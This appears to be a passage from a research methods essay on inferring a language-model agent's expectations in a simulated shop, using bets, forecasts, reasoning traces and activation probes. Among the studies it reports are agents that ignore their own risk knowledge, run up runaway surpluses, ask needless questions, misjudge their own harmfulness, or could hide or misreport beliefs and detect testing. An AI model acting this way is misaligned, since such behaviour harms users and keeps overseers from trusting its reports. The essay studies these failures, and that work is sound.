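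Language models may err in the other direction. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. In a standard economic model, the advice implied unusually high patience. It also relied on simple rules and tended towards round numbers. If a language model runs the oil shop in the same way, it might hold 50 extra crates because it values the future highly or because 50 is a round number. Advice to households is only indirect evidence of how a model would run a shop, but it gives us reason not to treat a large reserve as a sign of worry.

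Habit is easier to detect, because a habitual reserve does not respond to its price. An agent that still holds the crates at h = 30 acts as if it expected a crisis on at least half of all days, and at h = 270, on at least 90% of them. If the agent has traded for a month without a crisis, it probably believes neither, and researchers should stop translating its reserve into a probability.

### Insurance and bets

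An insurance policy can separate an agent's belief about a crisis from how heavily it weighs a shortage. If a one-day policy pays 1,500 coins when a crisis comes, an agent that maximises its average result should pay up to 1,500p for it, where p is the chance it gives a crisis, however much it dislikes turning customers away. Suppose two agents both drop their crates at h = 3. One puts the chance of a crisis at 9.1% and counts a missing crate as a loss of 30, so it would pay up to about 136 coins for the policy. The other puts the chance at 4.8% and counts the loss as 60, so it would pay only about 71. If researchers offer the policy at 50, 100 and 150 coins in separate copies of the run, the first agent will buy at 50 and 100, and the second only at 50.

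Insurance does not remove the effect of risk attitude. The logarithmic agent with 2,000 in cash would pay about 142 for the policy, which would suggest a belief of 9.5% when the true figure is 5.3%.

A bet can remove that too. The designer lets the agent choose between two tickets. One pays 10 coins if the wholesaler closes tomorrow, and the other pays 10 coins if a random whole number between 1 and 100 is k or lower. Both tickets offer the same prize on the same day, so patience and risk attitude affect them equally. If the agent prefers the wholesaler ticket when k is 5 and the number ticket when k is 6, it puts the chance of a closure between 5% and 6%.

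This works only if coins are worth the same to the agent whether or not the wholesaler closes. An agent close to bankruptcy might value a coin twice as much during a crisis. If it believed the chance of a closure was 5%, its choice of tickets would suggest about 9.5%. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the prize small and by filling the shop's shelves in the copy where they offer the bet, so that a closure does no harm.

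Offering an agent a ticket on a closure reveals that one might happen, so researchers should offer it only in a copy of the simulation that they will discard, and mix it with tickets on other events, such as rain or a new rival. Even then, the bet can't measure what an agent expected if it had never thought about closures, because the offer changes its expectations.

### Changing only the evidence

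Researchers can learn something about an agent's expectations without knowing its private costs. They save the run just before the morning's delivery, make the delivery late in one copy and on time in another, and find the holding cost at which the agent in each copy drops its reserve.

For the wholesaler that is sometimes strained, the chance of a crisis tomorrow should be 5.5% after a late delivery and about 2.1% after an on-time one. With b at 30, the agent should give up its crates when the holding cost reaches about 1.75 in the copy with the late delivery and 0.65 in the copy with the on-time one. If it privately treats a missing crate as costing 60, both figures double. Either way, the first is about 2.7 times the second, so researchers can tell that the late delivery raised the odds the agent assigns to a crisis about 2.7-fold, without knowing the odds themselves.

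Choukhmane and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study gender. The model advised men to hold more of their savings in shares than it advised women to hold. They added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts, and attributed about a third of the gap to the label and the rest to what men and women wrote. They also report that prompts mentioning economic uncertainty led the model to recommend more saving, as a precautionary motive would. But people who mention the economy may also describe their finances differently. Adding one sentence about a possible downturn to otherwise identical prompts would give better evidence.

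### What menus can add

*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) shows that changes in evidence can reveal the probabilities themselves, not just how much they changed. The method uses contracts in which the available choices depend on public news. In Sadowski's example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and chooses its order size tomorrow, after learning the level of demand. The sizes available depend on a public measure of consumer confidence.

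In the oil shop, the news could be whether the next delivery is late, which happens half the time. Before it arrives, the agent chooses between contracts that will let it place either a large or a small order once it knows what customers want. It will use the large order only in a crisis and the small one only on an ordinary day. The contracts differ in their discounts, and researchers look for pairs that the agent considers equally good. Suppose they find two:

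- A discount of 10 on large orders after a late delivery is as good as a discount of 30 on large orders after an on-time one.
- A discount of 10 on small orders after a late delivery is as good as a discount of 9 on small orders after an on-time one.

The first pair shows that the agent thinks a crisis is three times as likely after a late delivery. Its private cost of a crisis drops out because it is the same on both sides. The second pair shows that it thinks an ordinary day is 0.9 times as likely after a late delivery. If x is the chance of a crisis after an on-time delivery, the two probabilities after a late one must add up to 1:

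$$3x + 0.9(1-x) = 1.$$

So x is about 4.8%, and the chance of a crisis after a late delivery is about 14.3%. Sadowski uses lotteries instead of discounts, so that the result doesn't depend on how the agent values money.

The contracts never mention a crisis, so this method is less likely than a bet to reveal one. But the agent must think that the news changes the risk, and with more than two possible situations, there must be enough different kinds of news to separate them. The value the agent places on each outcome must also not depend on the news. If a late delivery also made the agent care more about serving customers, the calculation would overstate the agent's belief. Sadowski shows that choices among these contracts cannot test this last assumption, so researchers would need other evidence for it.

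Researchers can also check whether an agent later uses the options it gave something up to keep. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare a person's choice of menu with what they later choose from it. If the person correctly anticipated every taste they might have, two conditions must hold. If adding an option makes the menu more attractive, the person must sometimes choose it. And if they sometimes choose an option for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must have made the menu more attractive.

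Suppose the shop agent can pay on Monday for the right to place rush orders that week. If it sees no value in the right on Monday but, when given it for free, uses it as soon as a crisis starts, it overlooked a situation in which it would want rush orders. If it buys the right every week and never uses it in hundreds of varied weeks, it expects a need that does not arise.

When both conditions hold, Ahn and Sarver can find a single set of probabilities and values that fits both stages. If the agent places a rush order on 5% of days and would pay 3 a day for the right to do so, each rush order must be worth 60 to it. However, this assumes that the agent expects to use the option as often as it actually does. The two conditions concern only which options the agent ever values and uses, so an agent that expects crises on 20% of days when they come on 5% could satisfy both. The method would then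 give the wrong belief and the wrong value. The method is therefore better for testing whether the agent overlooked a possibility than whether it got the odds right.

### Jays that stored their breakfast

Animal researchers face a similar problem, although they cannot offer their subjects contracts. A bird that buries nuts in autumn may expect winter, or it may bury them whatever it expects. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published two experiments with western scrub-jays that tried to separate these explanations.

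*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the first experiment, which used eight birds in cages with three rooms in a row. Each evening the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store, and then went without food overnight. In the morning, the researchers put each bird in one of the two end rooms for two hours. They always provided breakfast in one room and never in the other. After each bird had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole nuts one evening, along with trays of sand in both end rooms where they could bury them. The birds stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

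The birds might simply have linked that room with hunger. The second experiment therefore provided breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the birds could store both foods, they preferred to store each in the room that had lacked it.

Learning from earlier results could also explain the findings of many experiments of this kind. A jay that recovers its food may remember where it stored it, and store food there again because that worked. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* that this cannot explain Raby's results, because the birds could store food only once, on the evening of the test, and so had no earlier success to repeat.

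The jays could still have followed a rule that did not involve tomorrow. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may tend to store each food where they have not found it before, which would spread their supplies and protect them from thieves. Amodio and colleagues tested this idea against planning in Eurasian jays. Over nine mornings, the birds visited three rooms in rotation while the food followed a different cycle, so the two rules predicted different rooms. A bird that spread its food would store it where that food had been scarce, while a bird that planned would follow the cycle and store it where it expected none on the coming mornings.

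The birds did neither. In the version where food was either present or absent, the most probable explanation, at 72%, was that they ignored the differences between rooms. Spreading had a probability of 16% and planning well under 1%. This is only weak evidence against Raby's result, because it came from one test of six birds of another species, their visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, and the food in each room kept changing. Canada jays also failed to repeat the breakfast result, although *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) suggests that six birds may have been too few in that case as well.

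### A drive that needs no reward

A more basic objection is that jays store food even when it does them no good. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) never rewarded birds for storing food and gave them no choice of where to put it, but the birds kept storing it. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson note in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that jays even store stones when they have no suitable food. The amount a jay stores is therefore poor evidence of what it expects.

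But Raby and colleagues measured how the birds divided their food between rooms, and a general drive to store food would not explain a preference for one room. When de Kort and colleagues offered two places to store food and rewarded only one, the birds quickly learned to use it. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made stored worms taste bad before the jays recovered them. Within two trials, the birds were storing fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped storing worms, although they still preferred fresh worms when they could eat them at once. So jays have a drive to store food, but they adjust what they store and where.

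This adjustment need not involve imagining the future. Brea and colleagues built a simulated bird that learned from reward and remembered its stores but never planned. Its tendency to store a food in a room grew whenever it was there and hungry for that food. A bird that has just eaten peanuts can still want kibble, so this rule could explain the second breakfast experiment as well as the first. The model accounted for the results of 28 experiments about as well as a version that planned. However, Brea and colleagues fitted the models to each experiment separately, and neither model captured the large differences between experiments with the same settings for all. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, still treats Raby's results as evidence of planning.

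The research on jays suggests a test for the oil shop that does not require settling this dispute. Researchers can read an expectation from an agent's reserve only if the reserve grows when evidence makes a future need more likely and shrinks when evidence makes that need less likely. An agent could pass this test by following a learned rule, as the simulated bird did, so passing does not prove that it reasons about the future.

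The evidence has to be strong enough to change a reasonable agent's expectations. An agent that has seen 100 crises in 2,000 days should still put the daily chance at about 5% after another 30 quiet days. Its long experience, rather than habit, would explain why it kept the same reserve.

### Three agents with the same stockpile

Suppose three shop agents each hold 50 extra crates on the evening of day 39, and a crisis comes the next morning. The first read in its prompt that the wholesaler would close on day 40. The second inferred a risk from a late delivery on the morning of day 39. The third always holds 50. The fork test gives the same result for all three, because each reserve prevents a loss of 1,500.

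Researchers can tell them apart by copying each run, changing one thing and counting the extra crates the agent holds that evening. If the first two respond sensibly, the results should look like this.

| Change in the copy | Told of the closure | Inferred the risk | Always hoards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The morning's delivery comes on time | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Holding cost rises from 1 to 3 for the night | 50 | 0 | 50 |
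| The wholesaler guarantees refills within the hour all week | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The agent that inferred the risk puts the chance of a crisis at 5.5%, so it drops its crates when the delivery comes on time or storage becomes expensive. The agent that read the announcement is certain of a crisis and has no reason to respond to either change, so it behaves just like the hoarder in those two copies. Only the guarantee distinguishes them. The reserve kept by the agent that read the announcement still reflects an expectation, but the designer supplied it.

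The hoarder keeps its crates even when it has no use for them and storing them costs more. Researchers would still need to find out why, since an agent that did not read the guarantee would behave the same way.

### A surplus that no shortage could explain

Language models have built up surpluses of this kind in a very simple world. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep two quantities near a target of 100 for 100 steps. Each quantity rose or fell at random, and the model could add to either but not subtract. It earned a point for each unit it added, but once a quantity was more than 10 above or below the target, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of difference from the target. The model received an explanation of the task in its prompt and could see all its past actions and their results.

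In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to the target for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 too high. In another, it kept increasing the amount it added by 5, eventually adding 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. By then it was losing about 110,000 points a step because of the surplus.

Preparing for a shortage cannot explain a surplus that large. In the runs printed in the paper, random changes never lowered a quantity by more than 7 in a step, so even 100 drops of that size in a row would have used up only 700 units. General confusion doesn't explain it well either, because in the same run the model kept the other quantity within about 10 of its target. Both models also did well when they had only one quantity to manage.

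In another task, the models divided up to 10 units a step between two goals, and each goal brought smaller rewards as its total grew. They also lost points for letting the two totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same goal from step 11 to the end. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a run where the prompt included a hint about balancing the two.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble those of runaway optimisers, which keep increasing one quantity at the expense of everything else. They also suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. A harvesting task supports the second explanation. GPT-4o mini repeatedly took 2, 3 and then 4 units, even when the supply was full, so it got less than it could have.

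Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the record of past actions halfway through a run while keeping the instructions and current quantities. The models did not need that record to do the task. A model that was repeating its own past actions should then return to the target, while one that treated larger quantities as better should keep adding.

The paper prints selected runs and does not report how often each failure occurred. It also tested only two small models, now well out of date, with ten runs of each task per model. It is therefore evidence that a model can accumulate without expecting a need, but not that current models tend to. If researchers had changed the evidence at step 20 of the run that ended 227 too high, they would probably have seen a model that added when a quantity fell and stopped when it rose, so they should repeat the test late in the episode,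 when the agent has a long record of its own choices to copy.

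## Asking agents what they expect and reading their internal states

Researchers can also ask a language-model agent how likely it thinks a crisis is. This takes less work than testing its choices at several holding costs, and the answer is already a probability, so they don't have to guess how much the agent dislikes turning customers away. But the question may prompt the agent to consider a crisis it wouldn't otherwise have considered, and the agent may not act on its answer.

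### Scoring a forecast

A question about what an agent expects has to specify an event and a period. If crises start on 5% of days, the right answer to "How likely is a crisis to start tomorrow?" is 5%, but the right answer for at least one crisis starting in the next 60 days is about 95%. An agent that answers 5% both times has probably ignored the period.

The usual way to score such answers is the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If the agent gives an event the probability f, its score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. When the true probability is p, the average score is

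$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The last term is smallest when f equals p, so an agent should state its true belief to get a good score. It is less clear whether a language model tries to score well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

Rare events make forecasts hard to tell apart. Suppose a shock comes in 10% of runs. A forecast of 10% scores 0.0900 on average and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0925, a difference of only 0.0025. In a single run, the lower forecast scores 0.0925 worse if the shock comes and 0.0075 better if it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03. For the average difference to reach two standard errors, the number of runs n must satisfy

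$$0.0025 = \frac{2 \times 0.03}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 24^2 = 576.$$

Skill at reading warning signs is even harder to detect. With the wholesaler that is sometimes strained, one agent might say 5.5% after each late delivery and 2.1% after each on-time one, while another always says 2.8%. The first agent's average score is better by only about 0.0002, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 4,000 days of trading.

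The designer of a simulated world can calculate what a reasonable agent would believe and compare the agent's answers with that. The calculation should use the evidence the agent has, not the hidden schedule of shocks. An agent that began with no idea of the odds and has seen ten days without a shock should put the chance of one the next day at about 8%, even if the true rate is 5%. If an agent's answers average 5% and vary by 3 percentage points between copies of a run, 20 copies are enough to distinguish that average from 10%.

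### When the question gives the crisis away

A question about closures, like the offer of a bet, can make the agent think of a closure. It may then buy extra oil, in which case the researchers will have caused the preparation they wanted to measure. The agent may also infer from the question that it is in a test.

The simplest remedy is again to ask the question in a copy of the run and then discard the copy. This isn't possible in experiments with people, and Yamin and colleagues note that asking people for their beliefs can "contaminate" what they do next. With language models, they avoided the problem by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. As with a bet, this stops the question from changing the agent's behaviour, but the question can still affect the agent's answer.

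The copy should also include any reasoning the agent has already written that evening. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before. A copy that reasons from scratch may therefore form a different expectation from the one behind the agent's order.

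Researchers can also hide the question among others about things that will not happen, but each answer can influence the next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models on pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Changing only the first answer between "yes" and "no" shifted the answer to the second question. The direction of the shift depended on the questions and the model, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Instead, they can shuffle the order of the questions in each copy and average the results.

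Asking an open question first, such as "How do you expect the next two weeks to go?", shows whether the agent mentions closures without prompting. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't expect them, because it may have left them out to be brief. A mention also reveals little if the agent lists a dozen risks for any shop. A more informative test is whether it mentions closures more often after a late delivery than after an on-time one.

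Researchers can measure the effect of asking by questioning half the agents and letting all the runs continue. If 50% of the agents they asked later hold the extra crates, compared with 30% of those they didn't ask, about 46 runs of each kind would make the difference equal to two standard errors. Even if the two groups don't differ in this, the question may have changed what the agents said, because agents don't always act on their answers.

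### Do agents act on what they say?

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between what models know about risks and how they act. It tested nine models in three ways, using 328 simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered.

| Test | What the model did | Pass rate |
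|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judged a short description of the action | Over 98% |
| Identification | Judged the full record of the task | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continued the task from just before the risky action | 5–26% |

These figures probably overstate the gap. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed them all. Agents had already gone wrong on these tasks, which makes the execution test harder than ordinary work. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

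Still, when Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18% to 55%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 16% to 69%. The models evidently had knowledge that they didn't use until the prompt reminded them of it. Asking a shop agent about closures could have the same effect, which is another reason to discard the copy.

A model may also ignore a verdict it has just written. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested this with 60 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether a policy allowed the action. Just before the model wrote its verdict, the experimenters swapped its internal state between the two versions. The swap could affect the later action much more strongly when it also changed the written verdict than when the verdict was held at "block".

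Studies of stated probabilities find closer agreement, at least for strong models. Yamin and colleagues gave four model setups 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. They asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in another, asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the condition, adding the decision would not improve a prediction of whether the patient had it. A statistical test found extra information in the decision in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the amount was often small, and adding the decision clearly improved predictions in only eight. On average, it cut the prediction error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for the others.

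The same test would work in the oil shop. Researchers could take all the evenings on which the agent put the chance of a crisis at 3% and check whether crises followed more often when it had bought extra oil. If they did, the agent's orders reflected information that its forecasts left out. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

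Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They checked whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could explain all 16 responses. For the best models, it largely could. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. Researchers who use bets to measure beliefs should therefore check the results against another method.

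In both of these studies, each prompt asked the model to judge one uncertain event. A shop agent has to think of the wholesaler's troubles without being prompted, while it sets prices and places orders, which is closer to the execution test. Good agreement on single questions therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its expectations over 60 days of trading.

Researchers should also ask the agent about the wholesaler rather than about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback or misuse a tool. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models also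 described themselves as less harmful than the general agent. So when an agent says it would stock up after a late delivery, it may only be describing what a sensible shopkeeper would do.

### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal what they expect without anyone asking. An agent might write "The delivery was late, so the wholesaler may be in trouble" and then order 60 crates, although it might have ordered 60 anyway.

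In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Rajarshi Das, Parijat Dube and a colleague followed a small reasoning model through 250 games of 30 rounds each, in which it could cooperate with an opponent or exploit it. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They kept these questions out of the actual game.

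The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on an action. The belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always cooperated, and 88% against one that copied the model's last move. The action typically settled at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. However, in 95% of the rounds that the model ended with the wrong belief about the copying opponent, it had held the right one earlier in the round, which a researcher who read only the conclusion would have missed.

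The experimenters also deleted sentences one at a time to see how much each affected what the model was likely to write next. In the shop, researchers could delete the sentence about the late delivery, remove any later reference to it and let the agent continue. If the agent still orders 60 crates, that sentence was probably not the reason. An agent may also have a worry that it leaves out of the text. In one round, the word "exploit" was among the top candidates in the model's internal activity 605 tokens before it wrote the word.

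### Value estimates

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has a critic, a part of the network that estimates the value of the current state. Researchers can read this estimate without asking the agent. If the estimate falls after a late delivery, the critic has learned that late deliveries tend to precede losses.

One estimate combines the probability of a crisis with its cost, but two estimates can separate them if the critic uses the designer's rewards. Suppose researchers run the critic twice on the same evening, with 60 crates ready for the morning and then with 10. They subtract the ordinary price of the 50 extra crates and call the remaining difference d. If the extra crates matter only for tomorrow, then

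$$d = 1{,}500\,p - 50\,(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{d+50}{1{,}550}.$$

A difference of 35 implies a 5.5% chance of a crisis, and a difference of −17 implies about 2.1%.

The critic must be trained on both situations, so its estimate for 60 crates is unreliable if the agent has never held that many. If crises were more common in training and nobody corrected for it, the estimate will be too high. In many designs the critic only helps to train the policy and doesn't choose actions, so the agent may order 10 crates even when the critic's estimate is higher for 60.

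Language-model agents usually have no critic, but their activations, the numbers their layers compute while processing text, can also predict how a run will end. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used them to forecast which tasks an agent would fail. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the forecast ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a crafting game, the AUC after one round was 0.86 with one model and 0.81 with another. In an online shopping task, it rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three.

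A forecast like this may reflect only how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests its forecasts on tasks absent from training, measures how well they tell runs of the same task apart, and compares them with forecasts based only on run length. In the shop, researchers should likewise compare evenings in worlds with the same crisis rate. Otherwise they may detect only that the agent is in a dangerous world, not that it expects trouble tomorrow.

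### Decoding plans and future events

These forecasts come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe can predict some feature of the future on new examples, the activations contain information about that feature.

The clearest evidence that a trained agent uses such information comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, they trained probes to predict, from the agent's internal state, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested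 them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans decoded from its internal state became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the shorter route. They added the probes' weights to its activations to try to make it choose the longer one and still solve the level. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

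| Layer changed | Agent took long path | Random control | Box took long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a Sokoban network in more detail and found parts of its memory that store future box pushes. The network extends a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When part of a plan fails, a negative signal spreads back along the plan and removes its last few steps, so another plan can form.

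These results are strong evidence of planning, but nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so the plans concern only the agent's own moves and their effects. A similar probe in the shop might reveal what the agent plans to order tomorrow but not what it expects from the wholesaler.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for signs of future events instead. Four models wrote 2,000 stories, and probes predicted whether upcoming events would change a character, a relationship or the wider world. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead. But they beat predictions from the text so far only for the next event, so the longer-range predictions may have relied on information that any reader could use. The models also wrote the events themselves, whereas a shop agent doesn't decide when the wholesaler closes.

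Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by shifting the activations. In OLMo, one fairly strong shift raised the share of events that changed relationships by 17 percentage points, and the opposite shift lowered it by 24. In Gemma, whose probes were the most accurate, strong shifts in either direction lowered the share and often produced garbled text. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that shifting activations will control behaviour.

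To train a probe in the shop, researchers need many labelled examples. With the strained wholesaler, crises come on 2.8% of days, so collecting 1,000 examples of crises would take about 600 episodes. Labelling whether the wholesaler is strained is easier, because it is strained on 20% of days and 1,000 examples take only about 83 episodes. The probe might still detect only that today's delivery was late. Researchers can test this with an unfamiliar warning, such as the demand for payment in advance. If the probe also responds to that, it has probably found something closer to an expectation of trouble. Training and testing the probe require access to the model's activations, which for most leading models only their developers have.

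### Information that an agent has but does not use

A probe can show that information is present in an agent's activations, but not that the agent uses it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that asked needless questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. In four of five model families, a probe could detect from the activations that the request was clear, even when the agent asked. Changing the activations that carried this information had no effect on the agent's decision to ask or act. Changing the activations that predicted the decision turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions, depending on the family, while random changes did so in at most one case out of 74. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the agent's internal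 representation of the request did differ when it asked.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the beliefs that probes read from models' activations with the models' stated beliefs and actions in three kinds of game. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. In simple two-player games, shifting the activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, but in the other games the effect was often no better than chance. In about 95% of the simple games, the models would have earned more by responding optimally to the beliefs that the probes found.

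The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes found the most accurate information available, whether or not the model used it as a belief. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models knew more than they said. A simple predictor using only the game's history did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, the belief behind the 95% figure. But responding optimally to the models' stated beliefs would also have beaten their actual play, so the models failed to use some of what they could report.

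### A small protocol

In the oil shop, researchers could combine all three kinds of evidence as follows:

1. Train a probe on other episodes to recognise a strained wholesaler. Check that it fails when they shuffle the labels and that it reacts to an unfamiliar warning sign.
2. Save a run before the morning's delivery. Make the delivery late in one copy and on time in another.
3. Let each agent trade and write its reasoning for the evening, then save it again just before it orders.
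4. From that point, let one copy order without any question, and read the probe as it does so.
5. In a second copy, ask the open question, then ask for the chance of a crisis tomorrow among questions about other events. Discard this copy.
6. In a third copy, shift the activations towards "strained" before the agent orders. In a fourth, make a random shift of the same size.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 about 20 times and compare the averages after late and on-time deliveries.

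The table shows how to interpret some of the possible results after a late delivery.

| Stated chance | Order | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The agent expects trouble and prepares for it |
| Rises | Same | Rises | It expects trouble but doesn't act, or thinks the risk too small |
| Same | Rises | Rises | It responds to a risk that it can't or won't report |
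| Same | Same | Rises | The information is present but unused |
| Rises | Same | Same | The question made it work out the risk |
| Same | Rises | Same | It follows a learned rule, or the probe missed the expectation |

When an agent's stated chance rises but its order doesn't, researchers should first check whether the chance has passed the break-even point. An agent that goes from 1% to 3% is right not to buy extra crates, because they are worth buying only above 3.2%. If it says 6% and still orders the usual amount, either it isn't using its forecast or it treats a missing crate as less costly than the designer does. Lowering the holding cost for one night can help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that uses its forecast should start buying once storage is cheap enough.

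If the shift towards "strained" in step 6 makes the agent buy more and random shifts don't, the activations that the probe reads can influence the order. If the shift has no effect, the agent may not use the information in those activations, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

If the order and the probe's reading change but the stated chance doesn't, the agent may be hiding what it expects. There may also be another explanation. A weaker model, for example, may be bad at putting its expectations into numbers. Researchers should reword the question and ask fresh copies of the agent before accusing it of concealment.

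The protocol works only for dangers that the researchers have thought of. They cannot train a probe for the withdrawal of the town's coins without examples of it, and asking about it directly would reveal it to the agent. For such dangers, they have to rely on what the agent brings up by itself, in its reasoning or in answer to an open question.
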